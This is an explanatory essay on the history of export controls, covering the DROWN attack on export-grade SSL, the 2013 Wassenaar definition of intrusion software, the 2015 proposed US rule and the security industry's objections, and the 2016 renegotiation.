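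In SSLv2's export mode, a browser encrypts only five bytes (40 bits) of the session key with RSA and sends the other eleven unencrypted. An attacker records modern TLS connections, takes the encrypted secret from one of them, alters it mathematically and sends it to the SSLv2 server as if it were a new session key. The server replies with a message encrypted under whatever key it obtains, and the attacker finds that key by trying all 2⁴⁰ possibilities.

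The attacker then sends the same altered secret again. If its format is correct, the server obtains the same key, but if not, the server generates a new random one. The random keys were a defence against a 1998 attack that relied on error messages, but here they let the attacker tell whether the format was correct. After many thousands of attempts, the attacker has learned enough to recover the original secret and decrypt the recorded connection.

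To decrypt one connection, the researchers had to record about 1,000, make 40,000 connections of their own to the server and try roughly 2⁵⁰ keys. The computation took less than eight hours on rented Amazon machines and cost $440. One connection in a thousand may be enough for a thief, since it can contain a password.

Scans in January and February 2016 found that 17 per cent of HTTPS servers still supported SSLv2. Others were vulnerable because they shared an RSA key with a server that did, such as an organisation's email server. Together, these two groups made up 33 per cent of HTTPS servers, or about 11.5 million.

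### How much of the harm came from export rules

The exposure figures depend heavily on which servers the researchers counted.

| Attack and date of scan | All HTTPS servers | Servers with certificates that browsers trust | HTTPS servers at the million most popular domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam, March 2015 | Not given | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, early 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |

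These figures are counts of servers open to attack, not of attacks. FREAK also needed a faulty browser, and all three attacks needed someone able to intercept the victim's traffic. How much damage attackers actually did using these flaws is unknown.

The researchers broke keys that the export rules had kept short. Without 512-bit keys, the tampering in FREAK and Logjam would have gained an ordinary attacker very little, and without 40-bit keys, the main version of DROWN would have been impractical. Adrian and colleagues note that the export-grade key sizes in Logjam were meant to be breakable only by the NSA. By 2016, Aviram and colleagues considered all three kinds of export-grade encryption "broken even to enthusiastic amateurs".

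But old protocols and careless upgrades made the harm much worse. SSLv2 had other severe flaws and should have been retired regardless of the export rules, yet it was formally deprecated only in 2011, according to CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers*. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, meant to disable SSLv2 by default in 2010, but a bug let clients keep using it until January 2016, even on servers whose administrators had turned off export ciphers. Shared keys also roughly doubled the number of servers exposed to DROWN.

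Some operators had a sensible reason to keep old options. Mail servers often send a message unencrypted if they cannot agree on a cipher, so administrators preferred weak encryption to none. Bruce Schneier, whose book was at issue in Karn's lawsuit, told Dark Reading that the underlying problem was that "everyone wants backwards compatibility".

One version of DROWN exploited a programming error in OpenSSL instead of breaking an export cipher. It took under a minute on a single processor core and threatened 26 per cent of HTTPS servers. The error was still linked to the export rules, because it was in how OpenSSL handled the unencrypted part of the key, which the protocol needed only for export ciphers. Adrian and colleagues also warned that a government could plausibly break some 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman primes and then eavesdrop on 18 per cent of popular secure sites. That weakness came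 from many servers sharing a few primes, not from export-grade ciphers.

Green concludes that encryption backdoors are "never worth it". His evidence is strong for rules that make companies ship a weakened product, because the weak part can stay in use long after the rule ends, but it doesn't show that every restriction leaves such flaws behind. In 2026 Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, cited the history of encryption controls in the dispute over the US export order on two Claude models. That comparison has a limit. The export ciphers sat in millions of machines and each owner had to remove them, whereas an AI company runs its safety classifier on its own systems and can withdraw it in a day. The classifier may still slow defenders and deny them help while it runs, but it leaves no weak component in their software. A model that a company deliberately weakened and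 released for download would be much closer to the export ciphers, because the company could not recall the copies.

### The encryption rules that survived

Encryption never left the US control list, but exporters now have to do less. BIS lets American companies share encryption items with their foreign employees, contractors and interns, for internal use and product development, without the advance review that could take more than a year in the 1990s.

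In March 2021 BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) further eased the rules on published code by ending the duty to notify the government about most open source encryption code. The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the change "a subtle but important win for free speech". Notice is still required for "non-standard cryptography", which the law firm Wiley's memo *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* describes as generally meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. A researcher who has already described a new cipher in a public paper therefore seems not to need to notify the government about the code.

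The 2021 rule also relaxed the paperwork for many mass-market products, such as ordinary consumer software. BIS expected emailed notices to fall by 80 per cent, according to a legal memo on JD Supra, and companies' self-classification reports to fall by 60 per cent, according to the law firm WSGR. More specialised encryption products did not get this relief, and some exports still need a licence.

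BIS has been slow to update its guidance. On one page, it still tells developers that published source code is no longer subject to the rules "once the email notification" has gone out, as if everyone had to send one. The regulation requires the notice only for non-standard cryptography. A volunteer who relies on the page may send an unnecessary email, but does not have to wait for an answer before publishing.

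These rules show that an export control can coexist with open research if it exempts published work and requires notice instead of permission. They are weaker evidence that such a control can also keep a technology from adversaries. The government had largely stopped trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners before it made the rules this light, and anyone abroad can download the published code.

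## The 2013 definition of intrusion software

After uprisings toppled several Arab governments in 2011, those governments' archives showed that Western companies had been selling them tools for spying on their citizens. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (2015), which the computer scientist Anderson submitted with five advocacy groups, cites press reports from 2011. One described a British company offering spyware to Egypt, and another described an Italian company supplying Syria during its crackdown.

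Campaigners looked for a way to stop such sales. Lawsuits against the sellers drew attention, but it was unclear whether they would bring victims any redress, and existing export rules missed some of the products. Britain reportedly restricted one spyware product, FinFisher, in 2012, but only because it contained encryption. Maurer (2016), in *Internet Freedom and Export Controls*, writes that human rights groups originally drove the push for new controls. France and Britain, which had both been criticized for allowing the sales, each submitted a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its members adopted two new sets of controls in December 2013. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, note that little public debate took place beforehand.

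One set covers systems that monitor internet traffic across a large public network. To fall under it, a product must analyse the content of the traffic, extract and index it, search it by personal details such as a name or email address, and map people's relationships. Few products do all of this. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, written for the digital-rights group Access, Anderson studied sales brochures and manuals and concluded that this set missed even some of the filtering equipment whose sale to repressive governments had caused scandals. Korzak (2025) reports in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* that it was widely accepted. The controversy was over the other set, on intrusion software, where the drafters joined most of the conditions with "or" instead of "and".

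### How the text works

The drafters first defined intrusion software and then controlled certain things related to it, but not intrusion software itself. A program meets the definition if it satisfies both of these conditions:

- Someone "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat protective countermeasures.
- It extracts data from a device or modifies data on it, or it modifies the "standard execution path" of a program so that instructions from outside can run.

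Monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. The text gives three examples of protective countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running instructions stored in memory meant for data. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker cannot easily find them. Sandboxing limits what a program can reach on the rest of the machine. The execution path is the sequence of instructions a program carries out.

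Because of the two uses of "or", a program can be intrusion software without hiding or taking data. An exploit that gets past ASLR and runs a single outside instruction qualifies. The definition also applies whether or not the device's owner agreed, so it covers a hired tester's exploit as well as a thief's.

A note excludes three groups of products from the definition. The first is reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run virtual machines) and debuggers (which let a programmer pause and inspect a running program). The second is digital rights management software, which enforces limits on copying. The third is software for tracking or recovering equipment, if it is designed for manufacturers, administrators or users to install. Only this third exclusion depends partly on who is meant to install the software. Under a separate note, mobile devices and smart meters count as devices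 that intrusion software can attack.

The controls themselves are in three entries:

| Entry | What it controls |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology, meaning technical knowledge or assistance, for developing intrusion software |

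Companion clauses also control software for developing or producing the items in the first two entries, and technology for developing, producing or using them.

A British official explained the two-step structure in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each instance of intrusion software is different, and if the software itself needed a licence, any infected computer could lead to an export violation, for example if a traveller carried it across a border. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, based partly on conversations with people who drafted the text, adds that a direct control would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sharing malware samples.

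Two general notes narrow the entries further. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, as well as software sold without restriction in shops or online that buyers can install without substantial help from the supplier. The General Technology Note exempts published knowledge and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work not mainly directed at a practical aim. Much security research aims to get a particular flaw fixed, so researchers often cannot rely on the exemption for basic research.

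### Five products under the 2013 text

The commercial spyware console is the clearest case. FinFisher and the Italian company Hacking Team both sold an agent, which infects a phone or computer, and a console, which the police or an intelligence service uses to operate the agent. The agent is intrusion software and therefore not controlled. The console lists the infected devices, displays what the agent has collected and creates new agents. Anderson concludes that the console falls under 4.D.4 because it generates, operates and communicates with intrusion software. Equipment that plants the agent in files as people download them falls under 4.A.5.

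The General Software Note doesn't exempt these products, because the companies sold only to governments and gave them a great deal of help. A contract to install FinFisher's infection system in Oman included 45 billable days of work. The note does exempt spyware that anyone can buy, such as BlackShades, which cost $40. FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each device its customer wanted to infect. Attackers linked to governments have also used BlackShades against dissidents, so the entries didn't cover some of the abuse that campaigners wanted to prevent.

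A penetration-testing framework is a toolkit for breaking into a client's systems with permission. Because it generates and delivers exploits, it is hard to exclude from 4.D.4. Metasploit, a well-known framework, is exempt under the General Software Note because anyone can download its open source version. Commercial frameworks are less likely to qualify. Some sellers restrict them to security professionals to reduce misuse, and a product sold under such restrictions may no longer count as generally available. A company that checks its customers can therefore lose an exemption that a less careful competitor keeps. In AI companies' trusted access programmes, by contrast, vetting gives a user more access.

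Officials made conflicting statements about these frameworks. Some of the drafters told Privacy International that they had never meant to control legitimate security research tools. But the 2017 Wassenaar slides list penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item and open source versions as uncontrolled. British guidance from 2015 also controlled testing tools that were not mass-market products. In iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, Tom Cross, an executive at a security start-up, said this would prevent an international company from moving such a tool between its own offices without a licence. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that US officials also expected commercial testing products to need licences.

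Anderson thought officials could tell testing tools from spyware fairly easily, since nothing that FinFisher or Hacking Team sold had a plausible use in improving security. But he found that one FinFisher toolkit was based on BackTrack, an open source collection of security-testing tools. Some of the code was the same, but the rest of the product and the customer were different.

A proof of concept is a small exploit that a researcher attaches to a bug report to show that the flaw is real. It typically gets past a countermeasure and then does something harmless, such as opening the calculator. That fits the definition of intrusion software, but the two-step structure leaves the exploit file uncontrolled. The accompanying explanation may be controlled under 4.E.1.c, as technology for developing intrusion software. The General Technology Note, like the US exclusion for published work, exempts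 a public report but not a private warning to a foreign manufacturer.

Readers disagreed widely about this case. Privacy International thought that neither exploits nor vulnerability reports were controlled, and the 2017 slides list bug bounty reports, which companies pay researchers for, as uncontrolled. Anderson also argued that exploits fell outside the entries, but he warned researchers to consider export law when they reported flaws abroad. VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits, treated its products as covered. According to Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More*, the company announced that it would supply only approved agencies in approved countries.

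The British guidance suggested that a write-up on how to defeat a countermeasure and run outside instructions would probably avoid export control only if the sole result it described was launching a calculator. Cross objected that launching the calculator already means running outside instructions. He was right about the technique, because a reader who can make the exploit open a calculator can usually make it open something else.

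An endpoint security product, such as antivirus software on an office computer, often has to change how other programs run in order to watch or interrupt them. Officials and Anderson both thought such products were exempt, but for different reasons. Anderson put antivirus products outside the definition of intrusion software. The US Commerce Department accepted that they might "take steps to defeat protective countermeasures", but said they do not generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. If antivirus programs do defeat such countermeasures, the department's answer is weaker than it looks, because the central server that manages a company's antivirus programs installs and communicates with them. The General Software Note would exempt many home products, but might not cover a business system that the vendor installs and maintains.

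Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons* argues that an automatic updater is intrusion software, because it may bypass an operating system's requirement that a user approve each new program and then change data on the machine. Other code in the browser must install the updater or communicate with it, and that code falls under 4.D.4. The Commerce Department gave updaters the same answer as antivirus software. The blog calls the department's reasoning "nonsense" but accepts that Google could rely on the result.

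The blog's argument depends on treating a request for the user's approval as a protective countermeasure. The text defines these countermeasures as techniques to ensure "the safe execution of code", and an approval prompt is not much like its three examples. Chrome would probably be exempt under the international text anyway, because anyone can download it. An updater for factory equipment that comes with a support contract would avoid control only if "countermeasure" were read narrowly enough to exclude approval prompts.

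### The argument that the text described ordinary programming

The most detailed technical criticism came from Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*. They shared the aim of protecting dissidents, but argued that the drafters had confused a technique with one of its uses. Programmers routinely change the execution paths of other people's programs. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts calls to Windows functions and redirects them to new code. Companies use it to repair, monitor and debug software, and malware writers use it too.

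Some of these examples are weaker than Bratus and colleagues thought. Redirecting a program meets only the second condition of the definition. The software must also be specially designed to evade monitoring or defeat a countermeasure, which isn't the obvious purpose of Detours or the browser add-ons they mention. Their example of "hot-patching" is better. Engineers sometimes have to repair a program on a server that cannot be switched off, so they use a tool that searches memory for the parts ASLR has moved, then changes the program while it runs. The tool fits both conditions quite well because it is designed to get around ASLR and insert outside instructions.

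Bratus (2015) went further in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, arguing that intent had been part of the definition all along. The drafters wanted to describe what software does, so that officials would not have to judge anyone's intentions. But nobody can work out a program's "standard" execution path from its code alone. "Standard" can only mean the path the programmers intended, and they often disagree about whether some behaviour is a flaw or a feature. Bratus also doubted that the condition about countermeasures narrowed the definition much, because modern systems already block exploits that cannot defeat their countermeasures, and researchers have little use for those exploits.

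Bratus and colleagues also thought the two-step structure made matters worse. It allowed researchers to exchange individual exploits but controlled the tools that produce them, and security research depends heavily on those tools. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program many malformed inputs to see which ones make it fail. Early fuzzers only reported crashes, and experts had to work out by hand which ones an attacker could use. Newer tools can generate a working exploit, which proves that the flaw is dangerous, so the manufacturer knows to fix it first. The better a tool does this, the more clearly it falls under the control on tools that "generate" intrusion software.

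They gave an example of what defenders might lose. In return-oriented programming, an attacker builds an attack out of small pieces of code already in the target program. Early defences did not account for software that could find and assemble these pieces automatically. Manufacturers took the threat seriously only after researchers built tools that did this, and those tools would fall under the 2013 entries.

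Anderson read the text more narrowly. He classed fuzzers as debuggers, which the definition excludes, and stressed that "specially designed" sets a higher standard than being useful for a purpose. His reading works for a simple fuzzer that finds crashes but is harder to apply to a program whose purpose is to write exploits. As with other Wassenaar entries, each country also decides for itself what "specially designed" means. Bratus and colleagues probably exaggerated when they claimed that the definition covered nearly all the basic techniques of software engineering, but they were more convincing about automated tools for finding and testing flaws. Microsoft also considered the definition the control's main problem and wanted members to replace it or change it substantially.

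### Controlling exfiltration instead

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software", arguing that surveillance requires data to leave the device. Their definition covers two kinds of software. The first is designed to transmit data that it did not create, or data derived from such data. It is exempt if the data's creator, or a user or administrator of the system, gives informed permission, or if the system supplies the data as part of its routine and expected behaviour. Permission counts as informed only if the person gives it explicitly, through an interface that makes clear the purpose, the scope and every recipient. The second kind is designed to send data from its own network to an outside one, when nobody responsible for the first network directed the software's installation or use.

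They checked this wording against online shops, web advertising, phone apps, browser fingerprinting (which identifies a browser by small differences in how it works) and whistle-blowers' tools, and concluded that it covered none of them. That is doubtful for phone apps. They point out that users must approve an app's access to sensitive data such as location. But their definition requires a list of everyone who will receive the data, which a phone's prompt usually doesn't include. Read literally, the proposal could cover a great many ordinary apps.

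The proposal does better on some of the five products from the previous test. It exempts a proof of concept that opens a calculator, because that sends no data, and an updater that only downloads new code. An endpoint security product may send suspicious files to its manufacturer, but an administrator can agree to that when installing it. The proposal also would not cover hot-patching or most exploit generators.

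Penetration testing is a harder case. A realistic test may involve copying a client's files to show that a thief could. The client has given permission in a contract, but perhaps not through the kind of interface the definition requires. More importantly, permission depends on how the tool is used, and an export official has to classify the tool before it is exported, when no client has yet agreed to a test. The drafters of the 2013 text had tried to avoid this kind of question about use.

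The proposal also gives up the main benefit of the two-step structure. Bratus and colleagues wanted to control surveillance software directly, which means controlling the agent on the victim's phone. A researcher who found that agent and sent a copy to a foreign antivirus company would be exporting a controlled item. Governments could avoid this by keeping the two steps and controlling only the consoles and delivery systems for exfiltration software, but the boundary between a program and the tools that operate it would remain unclear. A spyware company could also avoid the control by selling a tool that only infects devices and leaving the customer to add the part that sends data out. The exfiltration wording would have restricted vulnerability research less than the 2013 text, but it was not ready to adopt.

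### The drafters' reply

In response to early criticism, people involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to control software for spreading and running intrusion software, such as FinFisher's large commercial systems. They said they had not meant to control the exploits, rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence) and other malware that researchers often use for legitimate purposes. The structure of the text supports this account because it leaves intrusion software itself uncontrolled, which the drafters would hardly have done if they had wanted to restrict exploits.

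Just Security's contributors accepted the explanation but still objected to the wording. A security auditor may use a rootkit together with a small program that installs it, and the contributors doubted that the two were really different things. They also asked how useful it is to regulate the line of code that installs FinFisher's agent, if that line is the controlled item.

The reply is also much weaker for 4.E.1.c than for the other two entries. Privacy International explained that a product is controlled only if its makers specially designed it to help build or deliver intrusion software. But that condition applies only to the entries on equipment and software. The technology entry, 4.E.1.c, covers knowledge for developing intrusion software, which includes a detailed account of how to exploit a flaw, whatever its author's purpose. The text therefore gave more protection to a researcher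 who sent an exploit abroad than to one who explained how it worked. Wassenaar members later added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

Anderson wanted officials to keep to the drafters' purpose, and suggested they ask whether a company advertised its product for surveillance, whether it sold only to police and intelligence agencies, and whether the product worked with a particular spyware agent. These are sensible ways to recognise FinFisher, but they mostly concern the seller and the customer, which the definition doesn't mention. Officials who followed only the definition's wording could control far more, and in May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed a US rule that alarmed much of the security industry.

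## The proposed US rule of 2015 and the response of security researchers

BIS usually puts new Wassenaar entries into US law without inviting comments first, but it made an exception for intrusion software. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export rules, told Congress in his *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016) that while drafting the US version, BIS staff had begun to fear that the entry on technology could badly hurt both government and private cyber defence. BIS therefore published a proposal on 20 May 2015 and gave the public two months to respond.

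### What the proposal required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence to send the new items to any country except Canada, and for later transfers between or within foreign countries. BIS listed penetration-testing products among the items. It interpreted the technology entry, 4.E.1.c in the Wassenaar list, as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which many defenders do professionally.

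The proposal was stricter than the Wassenaar text in one respect. It would have denied intrusion tools the exemption for software that anyone can buy without restriction. Published software and research would have stayed outside the rules. The proposal would also have removed nearly all licence exceptions, keeping only those for exports to the US government or on its behalf. Security products containing encryption would have lost exception ENC but still needed encryption review. BIS expected to make up for this with broad licences for certain customers and countries, but did not set out their terms.

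BIS planned to look favourably on licence applications to supply American companies and their subsidiaries, except in countries that raised national-security or terrorism concerns. It planned to do the same for government customers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and for "foreign commercial partners" in a group of friendly countries if they had a contract with the American company. Officials would judge other applications case by case and take human rights into account. But they would normally refuse a licence for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about or has not fixed. BIS could also demand the relevant source code.

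The proposal did not define "rootkit" or "zero-day". Bratus (2015) objected in his comment to BIS that antivirus programs use rootkit techniques to watch a system, and that "zero-day" means little more than "new" and depends on who already knows about the flaw. If read literally, the presumption of refusal would have applied to much original security research.

### How BIS's answers widened the alarm

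BIS tried to reassure readers by publishing answers to common questions, and some of the answers helped. Researchers would not need a licence to send someone an exploit, speak at an open conference or describe the cause of a flaw. But they might need one to explain how to turn the flaw into an exploit that reliably defeats a device's protections, or how to prepare the exploit for delivery.

An ordinary bug report often contains both allowed and controlled information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation could not see how a researcher could send a working proof of concept, which one answer allowed, without also conveying how to prepare an exploit for delivery, which another answer controlled. Bratus explained that manufacturers need the controlled information because an engineer who receives only a sample has to rediscover how it works, and may then write a patch that stops the sample but leaves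 the underlying flaw unfixed.

The explanation was exempt if the researcher sent it on the understanding that it would be published. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that manufacturers never publish many of the reports they receive. Sometimes they have good reason, for instance when the flaw is in industrial equipment that its owners cannot easily repair. Bratus's work on devices for the electricity grid depended on confidentiality agreements. Many of his graduate students were foreign, and discussing unpublished results with those students could have counted as a deemed export.

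BIS also confirmed in its answers that there was no exception for transfers within a company, an omission readers had hoped was an oversight. Bratus quoted Iván Arce, a co-founder of the testing company Core Security, on the consequences. Arce imagined an administrator at an American company's foreign subsidiary who wants to know which of her 3,000 devices have a newly announced flaw. Headquarters owns a commercial tool that could find them, but has to get a licence before sending it to her. Headquarters could run the test remotely, but would probably have to relax some of its own security controls.

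In an online answer about zero-days, BIS said that the presumption of refusal applied only to delivery tools, and that it expected few applications for such products, if any. The draft rule, however, applied the presumption to every item in the group, including technology, so companies had little reason to rely on BIS's answer.

### One bug report in five countries

At a joint House hearing in January 2016, Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described how a researcher in Poland, whose parent company was in the Netherlands, had reported a flaw in a VMware product (House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2016). Teams in the United States and Canada coordinated the response, and a team in India developed the patch. Several of the employees in the United States were foreign nationals.

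Suppose the researcher sent an exploit with a full explanation of how it worked, and nobody planned to publish the explanation. Under the 2013 text and the proposed US rule, the position would have been roughly this:

| Message | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| The exploit file alone, sent to anyone | No, because the entries do not cover exploits themselves |
| A description of the flaw and its cause | No, according to BIS |
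| The explanation, from Poland to the Netherlands | Probably not, because most dual-use items move freely within the EU |
| The explanation, from Poland or the Netherlands to the United States | Probably no individual licence, because a standing EU authorisation covers most dual-use exports to the United States |
| The explanation, from the American team to the Canadian team | No, because the proposal exempted Canada |
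| The explanation, from the American team to the team in India | Yes |
| The explanation, from an American employee to a foreign colleague in the same office | Yes, as a deemed export, unless the colleague was Canadian or a permanent resident |
| Questions from the American team to the researcher | Yes, if they contained further unpublished details of how to exploit the flaw |

Mulholland's own list was different, with licences from Poland to the Netherlands and from the United States to Canada, but none for India. But he was right about the American part of the chain. VMware could not have given the explanation to the people writing the patch, or discussed it freely within its own offices, until BIS approved. Approval for India was likely if the team belonged to a VMware subsidiary, since India was not one of the countries of concern, but much less likely if officials decided that an explanation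 of an unpatched flaw supported a zero-day capability.

The researcher could not have worked all this out in advance. Reports to VMware go to a shared email address that a global team staffs in rotation, and half of that team were outside the United States or were not US persons. Publishing the flaw immediately, however, required no licence. Mulholland expected some researchers to give up, some to publish before a patch existed and some to sell their findings on the black market. The exemption for published work had served cryptographers well, but here it favoured a form of disclosure that informs attackers and the manufacturer at the same time.

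### Who objected

BIS received 264 comments, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Some came from well outside the security industry, including one from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2015), whose members account for nearly 90 per cent of American chip production. Besides the problems with bug reports, commenters complained that the rule would cover tools for removing malware. They also feared it would delay security tests ordered by a system's owner, because testers often have to write new exploits during a job. Zetter (2015) reported that critics were comparing the proposal to the encryption controls of the 1990s.

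Martin and Willis (2015), an export lawyer and a member of the browser security team at Google, set out the company's objections in a blog post. They expected Google to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems, instant messages and even some conversations. They asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer, and for global companies to be allowed to share information with their engineers anywhere. Google depended heavily on reports from abroad, and had paid more than $4 million in rewards to researchers from over 30 countries.

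Symantec, which makes antivirus software, told the House hearing that it would need at least 1,000 new licences, compared with fewer than a dozen at the time. It said each application took about six months to prepare, while BIS estimated 58 minutes for its standard application form. Microsoft received over 1,000 vulnerability reports a year and thought that each might need three to five licences.

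These estimates came from companies that opposed the rule, and they seem to assume a separate licence for each transfer or report. The broad licences BIS promised could have covered many transfers at once, particularly between a company's own offices, but would have been less useful for dealing with strangers. Wolf noted that many people who find flaws are self-taught and unknown to the manufacturer until they report one, so they would not have had the contract that a "foreign commercial partner" needed. Some of the companies' examples were also exaggerated. Microsoft described an American researcher sharing an analysis of malware with an American software company, but this would have required a licence only if a foreign national received controlled information.

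Human-rights groups, by contrast, wanted BIS to narrow the controls but keep the part aimed at surveillance companies. Access and Human Rights Watch, which had wanted action against spyware sales, asked for this in a joint comment with Anderson and three other groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) signed the joint comment and sent its own on the same day, and Privacy International (2015) also responded. For these groups, dropping the rule would have left the problem of spyware sales unsolved. Symantec, VMware and Microsoft all wanted the government to renegotiate the Wassenaar text.

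The government was divided too. At the hearing, Phyllis Schneck of the Department of Homeland Security said her department wanted to re-examine the rule's merits, because delays in sharing information help attackers. Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation to Wassenaar, said the negotiators had meant to control purpose-built systems that act without the owner's knowledge, a condition the definition lacks.

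Wolf said that industry advisory committees had seen the idea before the United States agreed to it and had raised no objection. Symantec's witness replied that, as far as she knew, no cybersecurity company had been on those committees, and that the wording they saw differed from what Wassenaar adopted. BIS later consulted widely, but by then changing the international text required the agreement of all 41 members.

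Opposition in Congress came from both parties. In December 2015, about 125 members, more than a quarter of the House, wrote to Susan Rice, the President's National Security Adviser, according to The Washington Times (2015). Defense Daily's *House Urges Administration To Revise Implementation Of Wassenaar Cybersecurity Software Export Controls* reports that the members accepted that selling advanced hacking tools to criminals or repressive governments was a legitimate concern, but objected that the rule was broad enough to weaken security.

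### Evidence that research suffered

The best-known event affected was Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win money for breaking into phones. Ruiu (2015), the conference organiser, announced in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* that HP would not take part in that year's event in Japan because its lawyers were worried about the Japanese version of the Wassenaar controls. He said HP had spent more than $1 million on lawyers to study the question, according to Goodin (2015), in *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions*. HP itself cited the complexity of getting "real-time" import and export licences, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. This difficulty is plausible because the winners hand over unpublished exploits on the spot and the sponsor has to pass them quickly to manufacturers abroad.

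HP may have had another motive. MacSurfer's copy of Goodin's article included an update about speculation that HP wanted to sell TippingPoint, the division behind the contest, and HP did agree to sell it that October. But an HP manager told Threatpost that the company made its decision about the contest after consulting lawyers, and the speculation does not show that the lawyers' concerns were invented.

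The US rule was still only a proposal, so HP was reacting to Japanese law. The case therefore shows that the international wording could deter a large company even without BIS's additions. The obstacle was not permanent, however. Ruiu intended to hold the contest without HP, and *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017* (Childs, 2017) reported that by October 2017 the programme HP had withdrawn was back in Tokyo, with over $500,000 available in prizes. This was before the Wassenaar members revised the text that December.

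In 2015, a student at Northumbria University in Britain published his dissertation with some exploit details withheld, and cited the Wassenaar controls as one reason. He was probably more cautious than necessary, because the controls exempt published work. Readers still went without those details, though clearer guidance might have prevented this.

Symantec's witness gave the House hearing two further examples. She said that Symantec was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers decided what to do, and that other American companies, which she did not name, were following legal advice to withdraw from international research.

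These are a handful of cases, mostly from people who wanted the controls changed. They show that some organisations became more cautious, but not that fewer flaws were reported to manufacturers. In 2015, when most Wassenaar members had already adopted the controls, over half of the vulnerabilities reported to VMware came from Wassenaar countries, which suggests that reporting had not fallen. Some of those reports may have come from the United States, which had not adopted the controls, and there is no earlier figure to compare. But researchers in other member countries had evidently not stopped reporting flaws.

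### Why the same words caused less trouble elsewhere

By January 2016, 31 Wassenaar members had put the 2013 controls into law, and EU countries had applied them for about a year. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department told the House of Representatives that this had happened "without apparent controversy". Mulholland answered that the other countries had no comparable technology industry to harm. Van Diepen pointed out that those countries were all customers of American companies, so security information had to pass through those countries anyway.

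Van Diepen had little evidence. He still planned to ask the other governments about their experience. Foreign companies had also had fewer occasions to complain, because no other government had invited comments on a proposed rule. A control also causes little trouble where officials grant licences readily. Microsoft's witness noted that Italy had licensed Hacking Team to keep selling its software, even though it was one of the companies the drafters wanted to restrain.

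European law nevertheless gives good reasons to expect a gentler effect there. A German company could send a testing tool to its French office without a licence, and the standing EU authorisation covered most exports to the United States and a few other close partners. The proposed US rule would have required a licence for nearly every such transfer. BIS also withdrew the exemption for widely sold software, while European countries kept it. EU law has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a Dutch engineer could usually explain an exploit to an Indian colleague in Amsterdam without a licence.

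US export rules still apply to American products after they leave the United States, so a foreign customer who moved an American testing tool to another country might also have needed the US government's permission. Microsoft's witness said that 81 per cent of the world's security companies were in the United States. If that is even roughly right, a strict American rule would have affected a large share of the tools that defenders use worldwide.

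Van Diepen thought the government might be able to solve the problem domestically, because the entries were on the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list, which left each country considerable freedom in applying them. He rejected the argument that export controls are useless for things people can easily copy or find elsewhere. He said governments control the export of dangerous pathogens even though some live in ordinary soil and all reproduce. Mulholland held up a page with the code for Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL. The code was about 40 lines long, and he said anyone could spread it with a photocopier.

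Exceptions in US law could have removed most of the burden on American companies sending information abroad, but they could not have authorised a researcher in Japan to send an unpublished explanation to California, because Japanese law governed that transfer. This was the companies' strongest argument for renegotiating the controls at Wassenaar. On 29 February 2016, Langevin (2016), in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, told the House that the Obama administration had decided to do so.

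## Renegotiation and the narrower rule, 2016 to 2022

In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States had proposed eliminating the Wassenaar controls on technology for developing intrusion software, the entry that covered detailed bug reports. In the passage of her letter that the Carnegie Endowment (2016) quoted, she promised only further discussion of the entries on equipment and software. Some later accounts, such as Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, describe a plan to delete all the intrusion-software controls, which is broader than the proposal in that passage.

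### Why the 2016 round achieved little

The US delegation took on two outside experts to show the other delegations what defenders send across borders. Katie Moussouris had designed vulnerability disclosure programmes for Microsoft, and Iain Mulholland of VMware had told Congress about the bug report from Poland. Both attended the working groups from June 2016, as Moussouris wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* in The Hill.

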